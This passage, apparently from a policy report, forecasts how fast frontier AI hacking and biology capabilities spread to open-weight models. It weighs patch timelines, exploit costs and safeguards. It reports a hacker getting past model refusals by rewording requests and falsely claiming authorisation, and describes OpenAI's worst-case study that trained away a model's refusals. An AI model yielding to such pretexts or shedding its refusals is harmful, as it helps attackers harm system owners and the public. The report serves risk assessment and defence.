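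Lindner predicted in Fortune that a Chinese equivalent would appear in five or six months, which was close. Lindner allowed a year or two for an open-source version, which was too long because the Chinese equivalent was itself open-weight. A forecaster needs some evidence about a particular follower's habits before assuming that it will sell access first and publish the weights later. Z.ai had also published the weights of its previous model.

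In June, Z.ai planned to release an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, according to a news summary on thenote.app. GLM-5.3 arguably rivalled Fable at hacking in August. In Raschka's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had equalled Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability by 4 November, so an open-weight model did fulfil the prediction, but it came from a different company. Developers' announcements are useful because developers know more than outsiders about what they are training. However, developers also have commercial reasons to promise too much, and one success is not enough to tell how far to trust them.

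Other widely read statements can't be scored. In late April, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to become more common "over the next months", but gave neither an amount nor an end date. In July, Lawfare published an argument that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos 5.0-level model running on a desktop computer. This may be sensible advice, but it has no date, and a utility deciding when to replace its equipment needs to know whether that world is two years away or ten. Osman's forecast of a GLM-5.2-level model on a gaming card does have a date, but it is late 2027, so the forecast can't be scored yet.

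### A straight line to zero

Doubleword's forecast is the easiest to score. In June, Doubleword predicted that the gap would close on 3 December 2026, but on that day the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

A simple forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the trend line. The average lag on Epoch AI's index of general ability has been four months since January 2026, so that forecast would have been about 120 days, which is within a month of the actual 93 days. The comparison isn't exact, because the 93 days come from an Artificial Analysis index. But the trend line's error was about three times as large, and in the more alarming direction.

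Nathan Lambert's expectation that the lag would normally be 6 to 9 months is harder to judge. That range is too long for general ability on these public indexes, but it fits Epoch AI's October figure for hacking and is close to the 8 to 10 months that open-weight models needed to catch up on private tests. Lambert's forecast would be much easier to score if he had named a test and said whether to measure the lag on the day of release or as an average over time.

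Doubleword's error comes from fitting a line to the gap between open-weight and closed models. That gap shrinks quickly when a strong open-weight model appears just before the next closed one, so a line through a few such months can slope steeply downwards even if nothing lasting has changed. Forecasting each group's progress separately avoids some of this problem.

### When experts expected too little

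When forecasts of AI's spread have been wrong so far, most have been off by weeks or months, while forecasts of when an ability will first appear have sometimes been off by years.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a hard test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the institute published the results in July 2025.

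The mistake about timing also affects which estimate of risk to use. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached abilities such as this one. A reader who trusted the experts on timing would have used the lower figure for at least another five years, although by the experts' own reasoning the higher one was already relevant. That reasoning could be wrong too, since a good score on a test does not necessarily mean a model can help in a laboratory. But an expert who knows biology well may not know what the newest models can do, and it costs little to run the test on current models before asking anyone to forecast the result.

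It is easier to forecast when an AI capability will spread than when it will first appear, because by then somebody has shown that it is possible, other developers know roughly what to aim for, and past lags between first appearance and spread give a base rate. A defender whose plan depends on both dates should expect most of the error to come from the date of first appearance.

### When the trend itself changes

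A forecaster can also use the right method and still be wrong if the trend speeds up. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2024 and early 2025 it had doubled about every four months, but there were too few models from that period to show whether the faster pace would last.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Nine months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The two rates imply different horizons for that date:

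$$2^{9/7} \approx 2.4 \text{ hours}, \qquad 2^{9/4} \approx 4.8 \text{ hours}.$$

METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at just under five hours, with a very wide error range. The shorter record gave a better forecast than the full one. Tests on other technologies usually favour using all the data, but a forecaster who did so here would have been about half a year late within nine months.

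The two rates also lead to different plans. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. When the recent rate differs this much from the long-run rate, giving some weight to both is better than choosing one and reporting only its error range.

Hacking ability jumped even more suddenly in April 2026. On Epoch AI's hacking index, the best score rose 8 points between GPT-5.4 in March and Mythos Preview in early April, then only 6 more by late October. Extrapolating from the months before April would have missed the jump, and treating the jump as a new trend would have produced far too high a forecast for the next six months. A jump like this also makes a lag in months a poor guide to the difference in ability, because models released a month apart, just before and just after the jump, may differ greatly in what they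 can do.

Faster progress also makes a constant lag more serious for anyone relying on the leaders' tools. If horizons double every seven months, the leader's horizon is about 1.6 times as long as that of a model 4.7 months behind. If they double every four months, it is about 2.3 times as long. The wait for an older ability is the same in both cases, but the leaders have moved further ahead by then.

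### How few independent tests there are

The disagreement over GLM-5.3 matters more because there are only a handful of results to average, and they overlap. Z.ai, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute all tested the model on ExploitBench, using the same 41 flaws in one browser component. Their scores of 8.70, 9.8 and 8.34 out of 16 are fairly close, so outsiders can reproduce Z.ai's claim, but GLM-5.3 might not do equally well against other software. Epoch AI's index combines results from existing tests, so it can share their errors.

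All 41 flaws were public before the tests, so the models' training data may have included the fixes or even working exploits. Irregular found signs of a similar problem in a separate exercise, where models looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory played some part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also reconstructed code from memory, so all of the models' scores are a less reliable guide to how they would perform on unfamiliar programs, though the problem doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3.

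Irregular's own scenarios are probably a better guide to real attacks, but there are only 13. If they were a random sample of possible attacks, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate between 5% and 54%, and GPT-6 Astra's nine out of ten with a rate between 56% and nearly 100%. These ranges almost overlap, and the two models faced different scenarios. GPT-6 Astra is probably better, but the results are not enough to estimate a lag.

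Test results can also be out of date by the time they are published. On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been available for about five weeks. Four weeks later, it published the much higher scores for the newer model. A defender who relied on the first report would have thought there was still time to prepare when the better model was already free to download.

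## What the forecasts mean for attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

Less than five months passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that builds exploits almost as reliably as Mythos Preview. That time helped defenders only where someone used it to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed on people's machines. So whether a forecast lag is long or short depends on how fast people can do these three things.

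### The open-weight lag against the time to repair

Suppose the clock starts when selected defenders get a closed model that is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. For a flaw that either side could find with such a model, the defenders gain if

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < L + a.$$

The left side is the time to find the flaw, produce a fix and install it. On the right, $L$ is the open-weight lag and $a$ is the adoption time, which is how long attackers need to turn a downloaded model into a working attack.

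Figures from 2026 give a rough first answer:

| Step | Days | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | Most of Anthropic's partners found hundreds of serious flaws in a month |
| Check and report it | 30 | Assumption |
| Write the fix | 14 | Anthropic's average for serious flaws |
| Install it on half of the affected systems | 107 | Moody's median for flaws with no known attacks |
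| Defenders' total | 181 | |
| Open-weight lag | 143 | Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 |
| Attackers' adoption time | 60 | Guess |
| Attackers' total | 203 | |

The times for finding and fixing flaws come from Anthropic's May 2026 account of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives median installation times of 107 days for flaws without known attacks and 87 days for flaws that attackers already use. Moody's, a credit-rating company, took these figures from February 2026 data, so they predate Mythos Preview. Adoption time is the least well-supported figure. Epoch AI's researchers got GLM-5.3 to build browser exploits within nine weeks of its release, but criminals could be faster or slower.

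On these figures the defenders win by three weeks, but only for half of the affected systems. If the unpatched share halves every 107 days, reaching 90% of systems takes about 355 days from the release of the fix, and the attackers are ready more than seven months before that. It is more informative to calculate the share of systems that still lack the fix on the day attackers are ready:

$$u = 2^{-(L + a - r)/h},$$

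where $r$ is the day on which the fix is ready and $h$ is the median installation time. If the fix isn't ready by then, every system is open.

| Open-weight lag | Unpatched share if checking takes 1 month | If checking takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 100% |
| 4.7 months (GLM-5.3) | 43% | 100% |
| 7 months | 28% | 73% |
| 10 months | 15% | 40% |

Installing fixes faster helps defenders more than a longer lag. With one month of checking and GLM-5.3's lag, 43% of systems are still vulnerable. Doubling the lag would reduce that to 17%, while cutting the median installation time from 107 days to 30 would reduce it to 5%. The formula probably underestimates how many systems stay vulnerable, because some devices never get updates. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited.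 For 47% of them, an attack was confirmed more than a year after the flaw was published. Attackers would have little use for such old flaws if nearly everyone had installed the fixes.

### How a fix can start the danger

The inequality assumes that a flaw stays secret until attackers find it themselves, but a published fix reveals roughly where the flaw is. Open-source developers publish fixes in code that anyone can read, often before users receive the new version. The patch gap is the time between the fix's publication and the update's arrival on a user's machine. During this gap, attackers can build an exploit without having to search for the flaw first.

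Attackers are often quick enough to exploit a flaw before defenders patch it. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security firm Rapid7 for 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. The average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days. If patch installation follows Moody's 87-day median, about 95% of systems are still vulnerable a week after disclosure, though automatic updates make the share lower for browsers and phones.

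Heaton's median of 272 days from publication to confirmed exploitation probably differs from Rapid7's result because the two measure different things. Rapid7 followed newly exploited flaws in a single quarter, while Heaton covered a whole catalogue and measured the time to official confirmation, which can come long after the first attack. Only 13% of the flaws in Heaton's data had entered the catalogue by the day they were published. Defenders have to plan for a few flaws that attackers use within days and for many old ones that stay useful to attackers for years.

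Temporarily withholding the details of a flaw shortens the period of danger but does not eliminate it. By convention, researchers publish the details about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to update. With a median installation time of 107 days, roughly three quarters of systems would still be vulnerable when the details are published.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

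In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) directly tested the patch gap with an open-weight model. They set up GLM-5.3 to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources and gave it only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model had up to 48 hours per version. It succeeded if it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, with the visitor doing nothing but opening the page.

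GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider refused it.

The preparation was much more expensive. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic offline test environment. That is at least about $17,000 for each of the six versions.

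The six successes are also less independent than they look. For the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the one that the fix revealed. Mozilla repaired the second flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder from then on. Even six fully independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The same approach failed against Google Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

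The experiment does support one practical recommendation, to release updates more often. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random point in the release cycle, ships with the next version and reaches every user at once. If an exploit takes two days to build, attackers could use it for an average of 12 days per fix with a four-week cycle and 1.8 days with a weekly one. Firefox and Chrome both ship weekly now. If an exploit takes only 12 hours, the weekly average rises to three days, so browser makers would have to release daily or keep fixes private until release.

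Keeping source code private protects software less than it used to. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The success rates, 44% and 38%, are close, but the two programs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Nobody has yet published a similar result on closed-source software with an open-weight model.

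### What an attempt costs

At AISI's prices, $1,000 buys 11 attempts at a long simulated network intrusion with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (about $85 each), 21 with GLM-5.2 (an estimated $46) or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro ($1.19). A human expert's 20 hours on the same intrusion would cost $2,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour.

The cheapest model isn't always the best value. More attempts help when failure is partly bad luck, but DeepSeek V4-Pro also doesn't get as far into the network, and 840 attempts achieve no more than one if they all stall at the same step.

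Attackers also have to pay for more than computing. According to Anthropic's study of patches, a campaign needs targets, a way to deliver the exploit and a way to avoid detection. AI has mostly reduced the cost of building exploits, which used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise.

A simple rule connects these prices to the number of victims. An attack is worth making if

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what the attacker would gain and $c$ is the cost. With a 5% chance and a cost of $1,000, a target has to be worth more than $20,000. If the cost falls 5-fold to 13-fold in a year, as the price of AI capabilities has tended to do, targets worth $1,500 to $4,000 become profitable. Moody's analysts likewise expect small and mid-sized companies to become more attractive. The rule applies to attacks tailored to one victim. A browser exploit works on everyone who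 runs the vulnerable version, so even at $1,000 its cost per victim may be a few cents.

### How quickly attackers adopt the models

Attackers don't always have to wait for open-weight models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models with safeguards. The hacker's working files, which the research firm OALABS obtained, show that the attacks were partly automated and that the hacker often gave only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, the hacker got past the objection by rewording the request and insisting that the work was authorised.

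In the timing model, $L$ should therefore be the time until attackers can use any adequate model, including a closed one whose safeguards they can talk their way around. The open-weight lag is the upper limit on $L$. Safeguards may since have improved. In an October test of Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks at the first prompt for users without special permission, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). But Anthropic ran that test itself, and an attacker who keeps lying to the model is harder to stop than a fixed list of prompts.

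Cases like those of the 14 companies are still a small part of what security firms see. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and people still chose the targets in the documented cases. Christiaan Beek, who runs the company's intelligence work, told Help Net Security that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. GLM-5.3 was available for only the last month of that quarter, so the 8% figure is little evidence of its effect. The figure may also miss some uses of AI, because attackers have no reason to disclose their tools.

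Of the 442 published flaws found by Anthropic or its partners that the security company VulnCheck has tracked, attackers have exploited two, or 0.45%. That is close to normal for flaws only a few months old, because attackers never use most flaws. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Microsoft researchers found real attacks concentrated in a small subset (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), and exploited flaws make up about 0.7% of the 248,176 records in Heaton's study. The rate would also be this low if Glasswing had worked well and most users had updated in time. It is therefore weak support for Patrick Garrity's view, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), that the danger was exaggerated. The two exploited flaws also don't show that the attackers used AI.

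### What the head start bought

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what defenders can do with a few months' lead. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. By 22 May, six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the previous Claude model.

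In October, Anthropic raised the count to at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical in severity. Only some partners answered Anthropic's survey, so Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher. There is no matching count of how many flaws the partners have repaired.

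The record for open-source software is more detailed and much less encouraging. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives a total of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in 281 projects.

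The gap between finding and fixing then grew:

| Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

The ledger shows only fifteen fixes in eight weeks, so it is probably missing some. Garrity had counted 442 published flaws by November, about twice the ledger's number of fixes. In September, Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws while its ledger listed 202. Garrity (2026) also noticed this mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Several hundred repairs is a fair estimate for open-source software after seven months. That is few compared with nearly 38,000 findings, even if many of those are false alarms. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s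 Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches in May suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others needed to check its account.

Anthropic attributes the small number of fixes to a shortage of people. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws by 8 October. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The 14-day average for writing a fix is optimistic because it can only cover flaws already fixed. For most open-source flaws, the earlier table's column that assumes six months of checking is more realistic. In that column, a lag of 4.7 months leaves every system open to attack.

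Anthropic responded by sending unreviewed reports straight to maintainers who ask for them, a service that *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes. This removes Anthropic's queue but moves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 reports. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were minor flaws and nine still needed assessment. The model also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Where both ratings exist, it rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, and maintainers agreed on that level for only 51.3%.

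Companies patch flaws much faster when they own the code, because they do not have to persuade an outsider to read a report first. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic service based on Opus 4.7, a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws. But AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

All these repairs mean more work for the people who install updates. In 2026, Microsoft broke its record for the number of security fixes in a monthly release three months in a row, and each fix creates its own patch gap.

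In late October, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had built exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that the model combined four Chrome flaws to run code outside the barrier that normally confines a web page, and that the exploits are not known to have been used in real attacks. GLM-5.3 had just failed against Chrome. If the usual lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models applies from the date of the disclosure, an open-weight model could succeed between about the end of February and the end of May 2027.

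### Whether more effort favours attack or defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. In their model, a system has $N$ flaws, and the two sides search at random with enough effort to find $A$ and $D$ of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number is

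$$S = \min(N, A)\cdot\frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}.$$

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker is left with 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker is left with 25, but if each finds 90, the attacker is left with only 9. More effort by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, because the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a larger army can eventually cover the whole border.

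Their model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, and Glasswing shows how unrealistic that can be. Suppose the defender repairs only a fraction $q$ of the flaws it finds, and both sides find $x$. The attacker then has

$$S = x\left(1 - \frac{qx}{N}\right),$$

which peaks at $x = N/(2q)$. When the defender repairs everything, the balance turns in its favour once each side has found half of the flaws. When it repairs half or fewer, the turning point never comes, and better tools help the attacker until there is nothing left to find. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May. That share was bound to rise, but it had a long way to go. For Firefox, where Mozilla fixes what it finds, the original model is a much better description.

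Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, but they note that automated tools might find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in eight weeks, which suggests that AI-assisted searches do overlap. This overlap helps defenders only if they repair the flaws before attackers find them. If a defender has a long list of known but unrepaired flaws, an attacker with a similar model can expect to find many of them.

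*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a related objection about organisations that are slow to adopt new security tools. It points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence. A hospital that spends nothing extra on defence while attackers improve stays on the part of the curve where attackers gain.

Attackers' speed matters as well as the number of flaws. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several layers of defence before anyone detects them. In a simple illustration with ten layers, if an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each one unnoticed, about one attack in 1,000 gets through. If faster tools raise that chance to 60%, one in 165 gets through, which does as much damage as a sixfold increase in the number of attacks. The defender can restore the old odds by adding four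 layers. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve large transfers, and those measures work even when a patch is late.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is more useful to ask how to shift the balance further towards defence than to ask which side AI favours. The evidence from 2026 fits that view, since the same model led to quick repairs at Mozilla and a growing backlog among volunteers.

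### Restricting models, hardening systems or opening models to defenders

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren agrees, and argues that efforts to keep dangerous models away from bad actors have already failed and can't succeed, partly because a model can't distinguish authorised testing from crime without information about who the user is. Uren therefore thinks governments should put their effort into securing systems.

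This argument is convincing about permanent restriction, but a delay can still be useful. In the timing model, each extra month cuts the unpatched share by about 18% once a fix is available. The delay doesn't help if nobody has checked the vulnerability report or written the fix. Governments that want to get more from a restriction could pay for the checking, which was the scarcest resource in 2026.

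Anthropic's vetting programme, which has three levels of access, is meant to solve the identity problem that Uren describes. In Anthropic's 50-task test, safeguards blocked 46 tasks for users at the lowest level, which covers purely defensive work. They blocked none for approved professional attackers, whom companies hire to test their security, and the model completed 34 of the tasks. Vetting can therefore give some defenders access to a closed model, though a volunteer maintainer or a small company may not qualify.

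Supporters of open-weight models think this supports their case. Anyone can run such a model without permission and without sending private code to another company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Cisco has also released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls this overstated.

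Delangue is right that these models are useful to defenders, and one copied defence can protect many systems. But an attacker can use a new open-weight model as soon as it works, while a defender who finds a flaw with the same model has to wait for the fix to reach everybody. Open-weight models therefore help defenders most when they control the code and the machines, as a bank does with its own software, and least when millions of strangers have to install an update.

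### Weaknesses in encryption

Some repairs, such as replacing encryption, take years. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, publicly urged organisations to replace their encryption sooner. Unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. Weeks earlier, the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the press reports). Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption that protects much of the internet. But the companies believed they plausibly could break encryption with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article that interstice reposted on the forum LessWrong.

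VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused. Reuters has since reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, that Google's nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA is next considering security clearances for researchers, a first look at important findings, and limits on how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also speeding up their own move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

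For software, the left side of the inequality is a matter of months. Replacing encryption means changing browsers, servers, bank cards, cars and industrial equipment, some of which nobody can update remotely. In 2022 the US government gave itself until 2035 to do most of this. There is also a problem that software flaws don't have. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method of breaking them exists, so the new encryption protects only what people send after they install it. If data has to stay secret for $s$ years, the condition becomes

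$$t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} + s < L + a.$$

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for quantum computers that adds the time an organization needs to change its systems to the time its data must stay secret. By this rule, a hospital that needs five years to change its systems and has to keep records secret for ten needs 15 years of warning for the records it sends just before the change. If AI capabilities spread after a ten-month lag, a restriction that doubled the lag would give the hospital only 20 months.

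The case for restriction is still stronger here than for software flaws. Few organisations can do the research now, and a leak would do damage that a quick patch couldn't undo. A pause leaves fewer results to steal, and intelligence officials feared that China would steal them. But a pause at three American companies doesn't stop others from building models good enough to make the same discoveries, and past lags suggest they will need months rather than decades.

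How long the protection lasts may depend on what the companies need the computing power for. If they need it to run models that search for a better method, the cost could fall 5-fold to 13-fold a year, like that of other AI capabilities, or a hundredfold in two to three years. If they already have a method and need the power for the code-breaking calculation, the cost should fall only as fast as hardware improves. *The Price of Progress* assumed a rate of 1.4-fold a year, at which a hundredfold fall would take almost 14 years. Because the findings are secret, outsiders planning a replacement can't tell which case applies, so it is safer to plan for the shorter time.

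## What the forecasts mean for attackers and defenders in biology

A cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers, so a better and cheaper model helps with nearly every part of it. In biology, a person also has to obtain materials and make experiments work by hand. A biological attack can require advice, design software, materials and hands-on skill. Of these, only advice has clearly become cheaper and more widely available as quickly as AI models have. A forecast based only on the prices and availability of AI models may therefore put the danger years too early for a complete novice, yet be about right for a trained biologist who lacks only knowledge from a neighbouring field.

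### What models know about virology

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, uses the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge. The test has 322 questions, many about experiments that have gone wrong, and leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones.

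Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them, as *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports. This was the result that most of the specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had not expected before 2030. Models have improved further since then:

| Model | Access | Questions | Score in 2026 |
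|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Full test | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Full test | About 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | Full test | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Full test | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | Full test | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Text only | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | Text only | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Text only | 50.5% |

The GPT-5.6 figure is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The open-weight scores are from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the American developer Reflection AI compared its first model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models. Reflection used a newer version of the test and only the 107 questions that need no images. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable, and GLM-5.2's high score does not mean that it has caught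 up with the closed models.

Small differences in score mean little, even between models evaluated on the full test. Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on both an old and a new setup of the test. Opus 5 scored three points higher on the old setup, and Mythos 5 scored four points higher on the new one.

Two other SecureBio tests contain no images, so they give a rough idea of the lag. On general laboratory methods, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% in April 2026 and Kimi K3, released in July, scored 59.3%, which is a lag of about three months. On questions that only a handful of specialists can answer, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% and was still the best of the 13 models in Reflection's November comparison, so no open-weight model there had matched GPT-5.5 after seven months. Reflection graded the specialist answers with its own panel of AI models, which could explain a few points of the gap.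 The lag in hacking was also longer on harder tasks.

Models give this advice for so little money that price is hardly an obstacle any more. Safeguards limit attackers more than price does, but they vary widely between models. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best protected models refuse over 90%. In Reflection's tests, three open-weight models refused between 61% and 77% of such requests, and none of the other ten refused more than 36%.

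### OpenAI's worst-case study

Anyone with the weights can try to remove a model's refusals, so OpenAI tried it before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it on biology data and taught it to search the web more effectively.

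The retrained model scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, but not by much. On most tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

OpenAI's "High" level for biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell below this level, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

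The study is also one of the few to directly measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. On average across four SecureBio tests, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High. If the usual lag held, open-weight models would have reached that level in the first half of 2026.

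Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. A more serious weakness is that they measured gpt-oss against other open-weight models instead of a fixed threshold. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points more than the last, and each developer judges three points immaterial. After ten releases the score has risen by 30 points, and nobody has made a decision about the whole increase. Reflection made a similar comparison in November 2026 when it rated Beam's biological risk as limited relative to comparable open-weight models. Comparing a release with what is already public is a fair way to judge one developer's contribution, but forecasting when a capability will spread requires a fixed threshold.

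### Design software is mostly free already

Other AI programs are built specifically for biology. Some predict the shape of a protein, and others propose new proteins or genetic sequences. They are useful for developing medicines, and many are free to download. In 2025, for example, the Arc Institute published the weights, code and training data of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Google DeepMind, however, offers the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how molecules fit together, only to academic researchers who apply.

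Developers that have tried to limit misuse have mostly done so by withholding training data. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the data for its model Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale filtered viruses and toxins out of the data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. Epoch AI found safeguards in only about 3% of the 375 biology models it surveyed in early 2025. Withholding data is an imperfect safeguard, since later research found that further training could restore some of the capabilities Evo 2 lacked.

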